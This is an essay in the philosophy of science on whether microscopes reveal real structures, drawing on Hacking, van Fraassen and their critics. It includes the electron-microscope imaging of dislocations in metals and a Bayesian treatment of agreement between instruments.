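Van Fraassen replied to Hacking in 1985, questioning whether the two microscopes were independent and whether the argument of the grid was circular. But Kusch (2015) reports in *Microscopes and the Theory-Ladenness of Experience in Bas van Fraassen's Recent Work* that van Fraassen said nothing about manipulation. This is a serious omission, because microinjection is the part of Hacking's case that least resembles looking at pictures.

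A constructive empiricist could answer as follows, though this is a reconstruction and not something van Fraassen wrote. The screw, the plunger and the image in the eyepiece are all observable. The constructive empiricist can therefore believe that turning the screw makes a drop appear at the end of the needle-shape, or makes the cell-shape collapse if the biologist pushes too hard, and that anyone who repeats the procedure will see the same result. They don't have to believe that a needle has pierced a membrane. They will still say that it has, and plan the next injection accordingly, because that is part of accepting cell biology.

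This answer is consistent, and it shows what intervention contributes. If the biologist could only watch, they couldn't rule out that the drop appeared by chance when the plunger moved. By choosing when to turn the screw, and turning it many times, they can establish that turning it causes the drop to appear. But that doesn't settle what lies between these two visible events.

The difficulty is that the biologist relies on many such regularities, which are easy to remember and extend if they are about a cell with a wall and contents, but are otherwise a long list of facts about screws and shapes. A constructive empiricist can use the theory of cells to organise the list, but cannot explain why the theory organises it well by saying that cells exist.

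Seager (1995), in *Ground Truth and Virtual Reality*, found van Fraassen's reply to Hacking "formally correct yet fundamentally unsatisfying" and tried to strengthen it. Van Fraassen had called working within an accepted theory "immersion" in its picture of the world. Seager argued that immersion is more like entering a virtual reality than learning a language. The difference matters for microinjection because people in a virtual reality do more than talk. They reach for things and push them, and the things respond. Seager meant the comparison to cover work with instruments as well as theoretical debate and explanation.

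The comparison with virtual reality helps with one complaint, that an agnostic can't explain why working on cells feels so natural. A person wearing a headset can pick up a virtual cup skilfully, and be startled when it falls, without believing in the cup. But a virtual cup responds to the hand because programmers wrote software that keeps track of where the cup is supposed to be. If cells respond just as reliably, a realist will ask what keeps track of them. The comparison makes that question more vivid, though van Fraassen can decline to answer it because he doesn't think every regularity needs an explanation.

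### How it feels to look

The philosopher Paul Teller objected that people looking through a microscope don't experience an image. According to Kusch, Teller accepted van Fraassen's account for instruments such as spectroscopes, which produce a spectrograph for someone to read. But he argued that a microscopist sees the tiny hairs on a paramecium without first inspecting a picture of them. He thought that insisting they see only an image was as wrong as insisting that people see only private patches of colour, or "sense-data", and never tables. Van Fraassen can't easily dismiss this comparison, because he is sure that sense-data don't exist.

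Van Fraassen grants that Teller has described the experience correctly, but replies that we could connect the microscope to a projector and show the paramecia on a wall. Viewers would then readily agree that they were looking at an image, so the feeling of seeing the thing itself depends on how we arrange the equipment. He also distinguishes what happens to a person from the judgement they immediately make about it. Someone who trips over a marmot may experience it as tripping over a cat. Teller's conviction that he is seeing a paramecium is also such a judgement and could be mistaken.

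The reply shows that the feeling proves nothing by itself, which is all van Fraassen needs. It doesn't give anyone a reason to doubt the paramecium, since we could also film a tree and project it on the wall, and nobody would then doubt that trees exist.

Kusch tries to explain why the feeling is so strong. Psychologists once worried that people trained in a theory of the mind would find in their own experience whatever the theory described. Kusch thinks something similar happens at the microscope. The idea that microscopes are windows is part of our culture, so people who look through one spontaneously judge that they are seeing small things. Because that judgement expresses the idea, it can't independently support it. He says the same of manipulation, since only someone who already accepts the realist view will describe what they observe as moving tiny structures about.

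This view has some merit, but it does not easily account for Hacking's beginners, who grow up in the same culture yet have to learn to see through a microscope by handling specimens. Their later judgements may therefore owe more to practice than to a philosophical theory. Even if a theory did shape how people see, we would still have to ask whether it was true.

### Ordinary sight makes assumptions too

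Alspector-Kelly attacked the contrast between the tree and the paramecium. As Kusch reports the argument, a person who looks straight at a tree also assumes that light travels from the tree to the eye in the usual way and that the cues to distance aren't misleading. These assumptions can fail. In an Ames room, which is built crooked but looks rectangular through a peephole, people of the same height look like giants and dwarfs. Alspector-Kelly argued that if such assumptions don't stop us from seeing the tree, the assumptions behind a microscope shouldn't stop us from seeing a blood cell.

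Kusch answers that van Fraassen never claimed that ordinary sight is free of assumptions. At the lake, we can look separately at the tree, the reflection and the observer, but at the microscope we can do this only with the image and the observer, so we can check fewer of the relations. Alspector-Kelly's version of the tree case counts the person's visual experience as its third item, but nobody can photograph an experience or walk around it. Kusch adds that children can see trees without knowing about Ames rooms, whereas we expect an electron microscopist to know how an instrument can mislead.

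The first part of this answer is better than the second, which concerns how much we demand of experts. Kusch concedes that doctors and schoolchildren use microscopes successfully without understanding them. He claims only a difference of degree, which is a weak reason to believe in trees while suspending judgement on cells.

Alspector-Kelly also argued that an empiricist should care about reliability. We already say that people see things with night-vision goggles and on television, because what they seem to see corresponds closely to what is there. According to science, good microscopes are equally reliable. Van Fraassen holds that the limits of human observation are a scientific question, so Alspector-Kelly concluded that van Fraassen should accept scientific grounds for extending them.

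In reply, Kusch distinguishes two ways of understanding the claim that a microscope is reliable. A realist takes it to mean that the image matches a tiny structure on the slide. A constructive empiricist takes it to mean that the image correlates regularly with other observable things, such as the visible preparation and the readings of other instruments. Only the realist's version helps Alspector-Kelly, and it assumes that we can know about that structure, which is the point in dispute. Kusch calls the constructive empiricist's version the neutral one. It is neutral in that both sides believe it, but a biologist who reports that a lens resolves 200 nanometres plainly means more. Kusch has shown that van Fraassen can reinterpret such reports without contradicting himself. Since van Fraassen claims only that his view is coherent, Kusch thinks this is enough.

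### Moving the line

Other critics accept that belief should stop at the observable but argue that the observable includes more than van Fraassen thinks. In *Empiricism for cyborgs*, Toon (2014) draws on Andy Clark and David Chalmers's extended mind thesis, which holds that thinking sometimes takes place partly outside the body. Their best-known example is Otto, who has Alzheimer's disease and writes down everything he needs to know in a notebook. They say the notebook is part of Otto's mind because it does for him what memory does for other people. Their reasoning relies on what they call the parity principle, which says that if we would count a process as part of someone's thinking when it happened inside the head, we should also count it when it happens outside.

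Toon asks us to imagine a Martian with a mechanism in its head equivalent to a human eye plus a light microscope. We would say without hesitation that the Martian perceives cells. A scientist at a microscope has the same equipment, except that part of it is outside the skull. The microscope is therefore part of the scientist's perception by the parity principle, so cells are observable.

Van Fraassen had already answered a similar challenge from the philosopher Paul Churchland, who imagined humanoids born with an electron microscope over one eye. Churchland complained that van Fraassen would let them believe in viruses while forbidding humans with the same equipment to do so. Van Fraassen replied that "observable" means observable to us. If we accepted the humanoids as members of our community, what they could observe would become observable to us all, but otherwise we couldn't simply assume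 that their microscopes put them in touch with viruses. Toon thinks his own argument escapes this reply because its beings with microscopes for eyes are scientists, who are already members of our community.

A constructive empiricist can reject the extended mind thesis, which remains controversial, or point out that a microscope is far less constantly available than Otto's notebook. Toon answers that the Martian would still perceive cells even if its mechanism worked only after a good meal and the Martian sometimes doubted the results. He admits that it remains open whether a person plus a microscope counts as a person. The argument also works less well for instruments that produce pictures. If the Martian's head contained an electron microscope that made micrographs, the Martian would still have to look at them, and we could again ask what they depicted.

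Gava reaches a similar conclusion about light microscopes without relying on the extended mind. He borrows a test from the philosopher Otávio Bueno. An instrument lets us observe a scene if our experience would have been different had the scene been different, and the same had the scene been the same, and if we are in a position to know this. Gava argues that light microscopes pass because people can follow a living paramecium as it swims, look at it from several angles, prod it, and compare what they see with three centuries of drawings and photographs. A scanning tunnelling microscope, which maps a surface at the scale of atoms, does not clearly pass, because it is hard to know whether its images would vary with the scene as the test requires. Gava also accuses van Fraassen and Kusch of arguing in a circle. They say we can't investigate empirically how the image relates to the paramecium,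 but this is true only if looking through a microscope doesn't count as empirical investigation.

Van Fraassen says he doesn't mind much if people count light microscopes as instruments of observation, provided they agree with him about electron microscopes. He needs only some line that matters to our understanding of science. Accepting light microscopes concedes more than it sounds, because the fluorescence microscope is one of them. A constructive empiricist could then believe that there is something in the platelet at each place where Skaer's stain glowed, which is all Hacking's comparison was meant to establish. They could still withhold belief about the finer detail that only the electron microscope shows.

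### Connection without the senses

Toon and Gava still ask what humans can perceive. Norton (2025), in *Experience Generalized*, thinks this is the wrong question. In his view, experience has authority because it connects us to the world by an unbroken physical process. Human eyes and noses were once the best way to make this connection, but it does not require them.

His clearest example comes from chemistry. In 1836 James Marsh published a sensitive test for arsenic. A chemist using it turned any arsenic in the sample into a gas, burned the gas, looked for a metallic deposit on a cold pane of glass and sniffed for garlic. A modern laboratory can use a mass spectrometer, which sorts charged fragments of the sample by their mass-to-charge ratio and records arsenic as a peak on a graph. If the smell of garlic was good evidence of arsenic, it would be strange if the reading from a more discriminating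 machine were worse evidence.

Norton criticises Hacking as well, for asking whether we *see* through a microscope. Sight isn't a good enough standard, because it is prone to illusions and some instruments do better without anything like it. In ptychography, a microscope records many images, each slightly displaced from the last. They look like useless blurs, but a computer can combine them into a sharp picture. Researchers can learn a lot about a specimen this way without seeing it through the instrument.

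A constructive empiricist can reply that we can see the peak on the graph but not the charged fragments flying through the machine. To know that an unbroken process connects the sample to the peak, we have to believe the physics of those fragments. Norton therefore can't use his standard to persuade someone who is agnostic about them. His best response is probably Alspector-Kelly's, that we don't observe the light and nerve signals connecting us to a tree either.

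In a companion chapter, *Constructive Empiricism*, Norton argues that van Fraassen's real objection is to induction, the practice of drawing conclusions that go beyond the evidence. Van Fraassen has written that there is no such thing as induction and that evidence alone never warrants going beyond it. This causes trouble for his own view, because a theory's empirical adequacy depends partly on things that nobody has observed or ever will. Believing that a theory is empirically adequate therefore goes far beyond the evidence, just as believing in cells does. Norton also thinks it odd to tie belief so closely to human senses. If humans acquired migratory birds' ability to sense the Earth's magnetic field, van Fraassen would let them believe in the field, although people with compasses may already have mapped it better than any bird could.

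Van Fraassen answers that all belief involves risk. He believes that he had a father and that he once wrote a book, and he might be wrong about either. He chooses to take some risks and not others, and he thinks science requires fewer than realists suppose. This makes his position consistent. But it means that the line around the observable marks how much belief he thinks science needs, not where the evidence ends. A microscopist with good evidence for dense bodies may reasonably want to know more than science requires on his view.

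### What the agnostic gives up

In the laboratory, the agnostic seems to give up very little. In *Expanding the Empirical Realm: No Threat to Constructive Empiricism*, Gava (2024) imagines a researcher whose theory of how hornets fly has passed every test so far. The researcher puts a hornet's wing under a powerful light microscope, and the details are not what the theory predicted. A realist and van Fraassen would both reject the theory, the realist for being wrong about the wing and van Fraassen for being wrong about the image that the microscope produces from the wing.

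Gava was replying to Dellsén in *Expanding the Empirical Realm*. Dellsén argued that constructive empiricism can't explain why scientists want to observe more. His argument adapts an older one against a stricter view, that science aims only to be right about what people actually observe. On that view, scientists whose theory fits everything observed so far have no reason to make new observations, which could only spoil their success. Dellsén thinks van Fraassen faces the same problem when people extend the limits of what they can observe. If a theory is right about everything observable before the extension, some of the newly observable things may not fit it, making the theory unsuccessful. A constructive empiricist would therefore have a reason to leave the limits alone.

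Gava replies that nobody ever knows that a theory is right about everything observable, so no scientist is in a position to protect one. Gava also argues that images are already observable, so a theory that is right about everything observable must be right about the images from every microscope, including those nobody has invented yet. Building a new microscope therefore can't make such a theory wrong about something observable.

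The second point is convincing for anyone who, like van Fraassen, treats instruments as engines. It doesn't cover cases in which human senses improve or we admit new members to our community, so Gava has to rely on the first point for those. He argues that realists are no better off, because they too might waste money testing a theory that is true. But a true theory stays true however much people learn to observe, so a realist risks only the money. Dellsén has found a real difference between the two views of success, but scientists seem unlikely to act on it.

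The agnostic also doesn't have to claim that most scientists are agnostics. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, constructive empiricism is an interpretation of science, and whether it is correct doesn't depend on what scientists think of their own work. The encyclopedia adds that, judging by Beebe and Dellsén's 2020 survey of practising scientists, the view is not dramatically at odds with their attitudes.

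The distinction between an artifact and a real structure is the hardest thing for an agnostic to replace. Skaer wanted to know whether the dots were in the platelet or came from the electron microscope. An agnostic can instead ask about observable things, namely whether the dots come and go with the instrument and the fixing solution or with facts about the patient, such as bleeding easily and having pale skin. This question leads to the same experiments, and a haematologist who asked it would make the same diagnoses, but the agnostic still can't answer Skaer's question.

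The agnostic can also say less about why the next experiment should work. Someone who believes in dense bodies expects a third kind of microscope to show them because they are there. An agnostic who accepts the same biology expects the same image, but can justify that expectation only by the theory's past success in predicting images.

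## The case that trust in an instrument still needs theory

Hacking opens *Microscopes* with an objection to his own view. An imaginary positivist tells him that only theory makes anyone suppose "that what the lens teaches rings true". The rest of the chapter is his answer, but some philosophers think the positivist had a point. Many of them are realists who believe in cells and electrons as firmly as Hacking did. They reject his account of what justifies that belief, because they think people still rely on theory whenever they interpret an image or describe what they have manipulated.

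### Lines in a metal crystal

Metals are a harder case for Hacking than blood platelets. *The Theory-Dependence of the Use of Instruments in Science*, by the philosopher of science Alan Chalmers (2003), examines an early use of the electron microscope to observe dislocations in crystals. A dislocation is a line along which the regular stacking of atoms is disrupted, such as the edge of an extra sheet of atoms that stops partway through the crystal. Egon Orowan, Michael Polanyi and Geoffrey Taylor proposed dislocations in 1934 to explain why metals bend so easily. Sliding one whole sheet of atoms over another would take far more force than it actually takes to bend a metal. A dislocation lets the slip spread one row at a time, like moving a heavy carpet by pushing a wrinkle across it.

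For about twenty years the evidence for dislocations was mostly indirect. Some came from etching, which DoITPoMS's *Observing dislocations* describes for salt crystals. The etching chemical eats into the crystal fastest where a dislocation meets the surface, leaving a pit visible under a light microscope, although the dislocation itself is far too small to see that way. According to the University of Kiel's *Heroes of Dislocation Science*, such evidence left no doubt that the idea was sound, but nobody saw a dislocation until 1955 or 1956. IMT Mines Albi, a French engineering school, credits Hedges and Mitchell with observing dislocations in silver halide crystals around 1950. They saw specks of silver that had collected along the dislocations, so the two accounts differ mainly over whether that counts as seeing a dislocation.

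In 1956 James Menter photographed thin crystals of phthalocyanine, the family of dyes that Müller had studied with his field emission microscope. Menter's electron micrographs showed parallel lines 1.20 ± 0.02 nanometres apart. X-ray measurements had already put the sheets of molecules 1.194 nanometres apart. In places a line stopped, as it should at the edge of an extra sheet.

Menter interpreted the lines with Abbe's theory. The sheets of molecules act as a grating, and the direct beam and the first diffracted beam interfere to form the lines. Abbe's demonstrations had shown that the number of lines in an image depends on which beams form it, so Menter had to know which beams had formed the image to conclude that each line represented one sheet of molecules.

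Peter Hirsch, Robert Horne and Michael Whelan worked in Cambridge on beaten aluminium foil and published in the same year. Their microscope could not separate the rows of atoms in aluminium, but it showed dislocations as dark lines. Haley (2023) explains the method in *Dislocation imaging and characterisation in TEM*, a set of training slides for microscope operators. A small aperture beneath the specimen lets only one beam through to form the image. If that is the direct beam, places that diffract strongly look dark because the aperture blocks the diffracted electrons.

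How strongly part of a crystal diffracts electrons depends on the angle between the beam and the sheets of atoms there. At 100,000 volts, electrons have a wavelength of about 0.0037 nanometres. The most widely spaced sheets in aluminium are 0.234 nanometres apart, and they diffract such electrons most strongly when the beam meets them at a little under half a degree. A dislocation bends the sheets around it, so some of them meet the beam at that angle while the rest of the crystal does not. The dark line therefore shows where the crystal is bent, and it is much wider than the faulty row of atoms.

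The line can also disappear. Let **b**, the Burgers vector, be the direction and distance by which the atoms on one side of the slip have moved relative to those on the other. Let **g** be a vector at right angles to the sheets that are diffracting. Displacing atoms by **R** shifts the phase of the diffracted wave by 2π **g** · **R**, so atoms that move only within their own sheets make no difference to it. Lecture notes from the University of Kiel give the resulting rule, which is that a dislocation is invisible or very faint when

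**g** · **b** = 0.

Suppose a dislocation in aluminium has **b** = ½[1, 1, 0], in units of the crystal's repeating cube. If the operator tilts the foil so that the sheets with **g** = (1, 1, 1) diffract, **g** · **b** = ½(1 + 1 + 0) = 1, and the line is visible. If the sheets with **g** = (1, −1, 1) diffract instead, **g** · **b** = ½(1 − 1 + 0) = 0, and the line vanishes. If the line vanishes for two differently oriented sets of sheets, the atoms must have moved in a direction parallel to both. Two planes that cross share only one direction, so this fixes the direction of **b**.

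A sensible microscopist with no theory might distrust any feature that appears and disappears as the specimen tilts, and so mistake dislocations for artifacts. With diffraction theory, the microscopist can use the disappearance as evidence of the dislocation's type.

### Testing the metal and the microscope together

Chalmers argues that researchers could make a strong case for their observations, the theory of dislocations in metals and the theory of the microscope at the same time. He accepts that they used theory to read the images. This might seem circular if they relied on a theory of the microscope to read the images and then used those images to support a theory of metals.

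Assumptions about electron lenses could not have guaranteed that the spacing Menter measured would match the X-ray value. The match supported his use of Abbe's theory, which in turn supported his interpretation that a line ending in the image showed a sheet ending in the crystal. The Cambridge group saw their dark lines move, sometimes quickly and sometimes in slow jerks, along the planes on which aluminium was known to slip. Some lines crossed from one slip plane to another, as one type of dislocation can. The theory of electron diffraction does not predict where a defect in aluminium should travel, so it would have been strange for the lines to move just as dislocations should if the researchers had been wrong about what made them dark.

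In 1962 Whelan and Archibald Howie reversed the test, using images of dislocations to confirm a detailed theory of how the contrast arises. By then the movement of the lines, the X-ray spacings and the etch pits all supported the existence of dislocations without relying on that detailed theory.

A 1958 study of quenched aluminium relied less on the theory of the instrument. Hot metal contains many vacancies, or sites with an atom missing, and sudden cooling traps them. Some metallurgists expected the vacancies to gather into flat discs, which would collapse and leave a dislocation loop around the edge. The micrographs showed loops 10 to 100 nanometres across. Hirsch recalled in 1987 that the team had not done the contrast experiments that would have given the Burgers vectors. They identified the loops' type by ruling out the main alternative, and some loops glided as that type should. The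 number of missing atoms, calculated from the loops' total area, was about what the team expected. Here a well-developed theory of the specimen made up for what the team had not worked out about the image.

Such reasoning becomes viciously circular when a theory guarantees the result that is supposed to test it. Creţu (2022), in *Perspectival Instruments*, says the danger arises when the same theory governs both the instrument and the thing under study. The usual remedy is to calibrate the instrument on something else whose theory is not in dispute. Creţu also quotes Chalmers's conclusion that, in the right circumstances, the interdependence of theory and data "confounds rather than aids the sceptic".

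Swijtink's *Theory of the Apparatus and Theory of the Phenomena* discusses low-dose electron microscopy, in which a single exposure is usually too poor to interpret, so a computer combines several. Some of the programs start from an informed guess at the specimen's structure and correct it against the exposures. The resulting image could retain part of the guess, so it supports the guess less strongly than Menter's lines supported his dislocations.

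In the subtitle of *The role of theory in the use of instruments*, Rasmussen and Chalmers (2001) ask how much we need to know about electrons to do science with an electron microscope. Judging by the work on dislocations, the answer depends on what a researcher wants to claim. Anyone who watched the dark lines move along slip planes had good reason to think that something in the foil was moving. But to tell which direction the atoms had shifted, they had to know which sheets of atoms were diffracting. According to the International Tables for Crystallography, even at best, people can reliably interpret images fine enough to show a crystal's atomic structure only by comparing the observed brightness with values calculated from diffraction theory. None of these claims requires a final theory of what electrons are.

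### Describing what the needle did

Hacking's critics say that manipulation needs theory too. A biologist who reports injecting fluid into a cell has already described the thing they changed as a cell, with an inside and a wall. Without that description, they could report only what a constructive empiricist believes, and something other than the manipulation must support the inference from the shape in the eyepiece to the cell.

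David Resnik (1994) argues in *Hacking's Experimental Realism* that nobody can use an entity such as an electron in an experiment "without claiming to know something about that entity" (quoted in Sidzińska, *A Pragmatist Interpretation and Defense of Entity Realism*). The philosopher Alan Musgrave made the same objection, that someone who believes in a thing and nothing further about it believes nothing. He illustrated it with a joke in which he claims to believe in hobgoblins but to have no beliefs about what they do or what they are like, not even that they creep into houses at night to do the housework.

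Sankey (2012), in *Reference, Success and Entity Realism*, points out that Hacking thought we know an enormous amount about how electrons behave. Hacking called the basic items of this knowledge, such as the electron's mass, charge and spin, "home truths". He thought physicists could rely on them while using incompatible models of the electron and believing none of the models literally.

Part of the disagreement is over the word "theory". Resnik notes that Hacking reserves it for systems that contain fundamental laws, so low-level generalisations don't count. "A needle can pierce a cell wall" is not theory in this sense, but it is in the broader sense the critics use. Margaret Morrison objected that home truths are usually part of some larger theory and cannot be separated from it. That is plausible for the electron's spin, which is hard even to define without quantum mechanics, but much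 less so for the cell wall, because a beginner can learn that it bursts by trying it on a few cells.

Sankey raises a subtler problem about how a word such as "electron" refers to anything. Hacking adopted Hilary Putnam's view that the word refers to whatever causes certain effects, so physicists with different theories can talk about the same thing. But suppose "phlogiston", which eighteenth-century chemists thought substances gave off when they burned, had simply meant "whatever causes burning". Then the word would have had to refer to something, and chemists could never have discovered that phlogiston doesn't exist. To allow for that discovery, the word's meaning has to include a description that might turn out false. Hacking therefore needs at least a few true beliefs about electrons, though not a complete theory of them.

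Intervention works in much the same way as the dislocation experiments. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Experiment in Physics* says that when an intervention has its predicted effect, people gain confidence both in the apparatus and in what they observed with it. When a biologist predicts that the cell wall will give way as the needle reaches it, the prediction depends on beliefs about the needle, the image and the cell. If the wall does give way, that supports all of these beliefs together. Hacking can fairly reply that they are modest and easy to test in other ways, but he cannot deny that the prediction depends on them.

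### Electrons that physicists can spray

Most of these critics were attacking a bolder argument than the one in *Microscopes*. A friend of Hacking's, who was looking for free quarks by gradually changing the electric charge on a tiny ball of niobium, told him that they sprayed the ball with positrons to raise the charge or electrons to lower it. Hacking wrote, "if you can spray them then they are real." His main example was PEGGY II, a machine that fired electrons with their spins aligned to study something else, the weak nuclear force.

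In *Microscopes*, Hacking asks whether a feature of an image belongs to the specimen, and he counts manipulation as one of several reasons to think it does. In his argument about electrons, manipulation is enough by itself to justify believing in a thing, provided that scientists use the thing as a tool to investigate something else. Dense bodies would not obviously pass this test, since Skaer compared pictures of them and did not use them to study anything else. So the argument about electrons could fail without weakening the one about microscopes.

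Resnik reads the bolder argument as an inference to the best explanation, in which the reality of electrons is supposed to explain why instruments work so reliably. Reiner and Pierson (1995), in *Hacking's Experimental Realism*, agree and conclude that it is as weak as other realist arguments. Opponents of realism question whether the best explanation of science's success is likely to be true, so an argument that depends on that assumption will not persuade them.

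Hacking denied that he was inferring the reality of electrons from success, saying that this "gets the time-order wrong", since physicists rely on what they know about electrons when they design the machine. This describes how physicists think well, but someone who asks whether they are right to rely on electrons still wants a reason, and the obvious one is that machines designed in this way work. Reiner and Pierson are right about the form of the argument, but it doesn't follow that all arguments of that form are equally weak. The team that studied quenched aluminium inferred a particular cause, ruled out its main rival and checked the number of missing atoms. No one can run comparable checks on the general claim that science succeeds because it is true.

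In *What is Hacking's Argument for Entity Realism?*, Miller finds five ways to read the argument. One of them draws on the Italian philosopher Giambattista Vico, who held that people truly know what they make.

| Reading | Why we should believe in electrons | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| No miracles | Without electrons, the success of the experiments would be a miracle | It will not convince people who reject inference to the best explanation |
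| Indispensability | Physicists cannot work without treating electrons as real, so consistency requires them to believe | It is unclear why everyone else should defer to physicists, or why a belief that reason requires must be true |
| Transcendental | Such experiments are possible only if electrons exist | Physicists have manipulated things whose existence they doubted |
| Maker's knowledge | People who reliably produce effects with electrons thereby know electrons | People can produce an effect without fully understanding its cause |
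| No argument | Laboratory work shows directly that electrons are real | Electrons are not plain to see in the way that hands are |

Miller thinks the first three readings could reinforce one another, while the last two fit badly with them and with each other. The table also shows where van Fraassen disagrees with Hacking. He can reject the no-miracles reading because he doesn't think every success needs an explanation, and the indispensability reading because accepting a theory, in his sense, already includes working as though electrons were real. The transcendental reading would be the strongest against him, since belief in electrons would follow from facts he already grants, but Miller finds only a sketch of such an argument in Hacking.

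### Manipulating what isn't there

Axel Gelfert argued in 2003 that people can manipulate things that do not exist. His examples include "holes" in semiconductors. When an electron is missing from a nearly full set of states, a neighbouring electron can move into the gap and leave a new gap behind it. The gap drifts through the material like a positively charged particle, although the only particles moving are electrons. Physicists call holes and similar patterns quasi-particles. Sidzińska reports Gelfert's claim that experimenters can put a spin on quasi-particles and inject a current of them from one thin film into another. Gelfert says that quasi-particles "ain't real", even though they pass Hacking's test.

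Dislocations make this verdict look less certain. Like a hole, a dislocation is a fault in the arrangement of other things, and it can travel a long way while the atoms around it hardly move. Metallurgists readily call dislocations real. We could say the same of holes while denying that they are an extra kind of particle alongside electrons. Whatever we call them, holes are not artifacts, because they belong to the semiconductor and not to the measuring equipment. Gelfert's example shows that successful manipulation doesn't establish what sort of thing we have manipulated. It leaves Hacking's argument about microscopes largely intact, since that argument only distinguishes structures in the specimen from artifacts.

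Hasok Chang's historical examples, which Sidzińska also discusses, are a stronger objection. Georg Ernst Stahl believed that he was adding phlogiston to some substances and removing it from others, and the substances changed accordingly. Count Rumford used mirrors and cones to direct what he took to be "frigorific rays", or rays of cold. Both men produced real effects by intervening, but misdescribed what they were doing. Their success was good evidence that they had changed something, but not that they had correctly identified what it was. A biologist with a needle is in a much better position, partly because other methods confirm that cells have walls and contents.

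Sidzińska defends Hacking by reading him as a pragmatist in the tradition of John Dewey. On this reading, knowledge is the ability to act successfully rather than an accurate picture of the world. Home truths are whatever scientists take for granted while they test something else, and they can be useful without being literally true. Objections about the role of theory and about inference to the best explanation therefore do not apply to Hacking's view, because they assume that he wanted accurate pictures. In reply to Gelfert and Chang, Sidzińska argues that people can manipulate a thing without a very precise theory of it. She also argues that we could not meaningfully use our technology unless the things that make it up were real. *Five Theses on Instrumental Realism* (Baird 1988) had proposed a similar realism, based on what people do with instruments rather than on theories of the things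 they manipulate.

The most useful part of this defence is the distinction between what scientists are testing and what they take for granted. It fits the work on dislocations, where researchers could rely on the X-ray spacing while testing their reading of an electron micrograph, and later rely on that reading while testing something else. The rest is less persuasive. If home truths are only tools, it is hard to see why "electrons exist" should be anything more. Miller had already asked why spraying electrons in a laboratory should persuade an antirealist who is not persuaded by the electron beam in an old television. The argument from technology only adds more examples of the same kind.

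### Three kinds of knowledge

Some of the disagreement disappears once we separate three things a microscopist might know. The first is a theory of the instrument, which explains how light or electrons form an image of a specimen. The second is how preparing the specimen by cutting, fixing, staining or thinning changes it. The third is a set of practical rules for which features to ignore and what to change to expose an artifact.

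Hacking thinks microscopists need both the rules and knowledge of the preparation, but can largely do without a theory of the instrument. He is surely right that such a theory cannot replace the other two. Bacteriologists could not have learned from any theory of electron lenses that mesosomes, folded membranes they saw in bacteria, might come from the chemicals they used to preserve the cells. Metallurgists have a similar worry, since thinning a metal until electrons can pass through it may let dislocations move or escape. The 1962 review *Electron-Microscope Observation of Dislocations in Metals*, by Orlov, Usikov and Utevskii, has a section on what is general and what is peculiar to the structure of thin foils.

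Van Fraassen's view implies that a scientist needs all three in some form, but can accept them without believing they are entirely true. A constructive empiricist can, for instance, use diffraction theory to predict which lines will vanish at which tilt without believing its claims about electrons or sheets of atoms.

Chalmers thought the theory of the instrument was part of the case for dislocations from the start. Critics who share his view can add that many practical rules are trustworthy because such a theory supports them. For example, operators now learn from slides like Haley's that a dislocation disappears when **g** · **b** = 0, and they can apply this rule without being able to derive it. The *Electron microscopy guide*, an online introduction, says that people can do a lot of reasonable microscopy without understanding the instrument, but that understanding it makes their results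 much more reliable.

Hacking could answer that a rule's record can justify trusting it, whoever first derived it. That is true while conditions stay the same. When an operator turns to a thicker foil or an unfamiliar crystal, the record may no longer apply, and diffraction theory is the best guide to whether the rule still holds. The rule also concerns the direction in which atoms have moved, and nobody can read that off a dark line without some account of how the line arises. With only practical rules and knowledge of the preparation, a microscopist may therefore have good reason to believe that a line marks something in the metal, but still need the theory to say what it is.

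## When agreement between instruments is evidence

The first disagreement among Hacking, van Fraassen and the critics who stress theory is about what to conclude when two unlike instruments give the same picture. Hacking takes the match as evidence that the features are real, because he thinks it would be a preposterous coincidence for both instruments to show the same false ones. Van Fraassen thinks the match may have other causes. The critics can accept Hacking's conclusion and still ask how he knows the instruments differ in the way that matters.

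### What a match rules out

Suppose an electron micrograph shows six spots in a cell, and we divide the cell into 100 places where a spot could be. There are about 1.19 billion ways to choose six places out of 100, so if a second instrument scattered six false spots at random, they would all match the first six only about once in that many tries. Real images rarely match perfectly, but even a match of at least five spots would happen by chance only about once in 2.1 million tries.

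Like the earlier calculation for platelets, these figures rule out only unrelated random artifacts. If a chemical left six grains in the slice, both instruments would show them in the same places.

Suppose that before comparing the pictures we think it 50 per cent likely that the spots are real structures, 40 per cent likely that each instrument produces its own spots, and 10 per cent likely that they are grains left by the preparation. A match practically rules out the possibility that each instrument produces its own. Real structures and grains would both produce a match, so their probabilities stay in the ratio of five to one, and the probability that the spots are real rises to 83 per cent. Comparing more slices prepared in the same way won't raise it much further, however improbable a chance match becomes.

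The philosopher Wesley Salmon used a similar argument about witnesses, which Hudson (2026) develops and then attacks in *Convergence Arguments in the Philosophy of Science*. Ten people report the same six-character number plate on a taxi. There are about 2.2 billion possible plates, so they can't all have guessed it, and the obvious explanation is that they read it correctly. But suppose the driver has fitted a trick plate that displays a false number. The witnesses will still agree, but they will all be wrong about the taxi's real number. Their agreement shows that they saw the same number, but not how it came to be on the taxi.

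### How much a second instrument adds

Often we only want to know whether a specimen contains a certain structure. Suppose we start with even odds, and each of two instruments shows the structure with probability 0.9 if it is real and 0.1 if it isn't. By Bayes's theorem, a result multiplies the odds by its likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the result if the structure is real divided by its probability if it isn't. One positive result has a ratio of 0.9 / 0.1 = 9, so the odds become nine to one, a probability of 0.90. If the two instruments' errors are independent, a second positive result multiplies the odds by nine again, to 81 to one, a probability of about 0.988.

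Now suppose that both instruments examine specimens from one preparation, and that 0.08 of the 0.1 comes from the risk that this preparation creates the structure. When it does, both instruments show it. Each instrument also has a small chance of its own, about 0.022, of showing a false structure when the preparation hasn't created one. The probability that both are positive although the structure isn't real is then

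0.08 + 0.92 × 0.022² ≈ 0.0804.

That is eight times the figure for independent errors. The likelihood ratio for the two results together is 0.81 / 0.0804, or about 10, and the probability that the structure is real is about 0.91, hardly higher than with the first instrument alone.

| Evidence | Probability if the structure is real | Probability if it isn't | Resulting probability that it is real |
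|---|---|---|---|
| One positive result | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.90 |
| Two, with independent errors | 0.81 | 0.01 | 0.988 |
| Two instruments, one preparation | 0.81 | 0.0804 | 0.91 |
| One instrument, two preparations | 0.81 | 0.0265 | 0.97 |

In the last row, we keep the same microscope and change the preparation. The only shared risk is then the 0.02 from the microscope, and the probability rises to 0.97. With these numbers, a biologist who can run only one more test should change the preparation rather than the microscope. If most of the risk came from the microscope, it would be better to change that instead.

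Adding more instruments can't rule out an artifact of a shared preparation. Even if the instruments never missed a real structure and never produced a false one of their own, the probability that the structure is real could not rise above 1 / 1.08, or about 0.93. If the whole 0.1 chance of a false positive came from the preparation, a second positive result would even lower the probability slightly, to 0.89, because each instrument would always show an artifact but sometimes miss a real structure.

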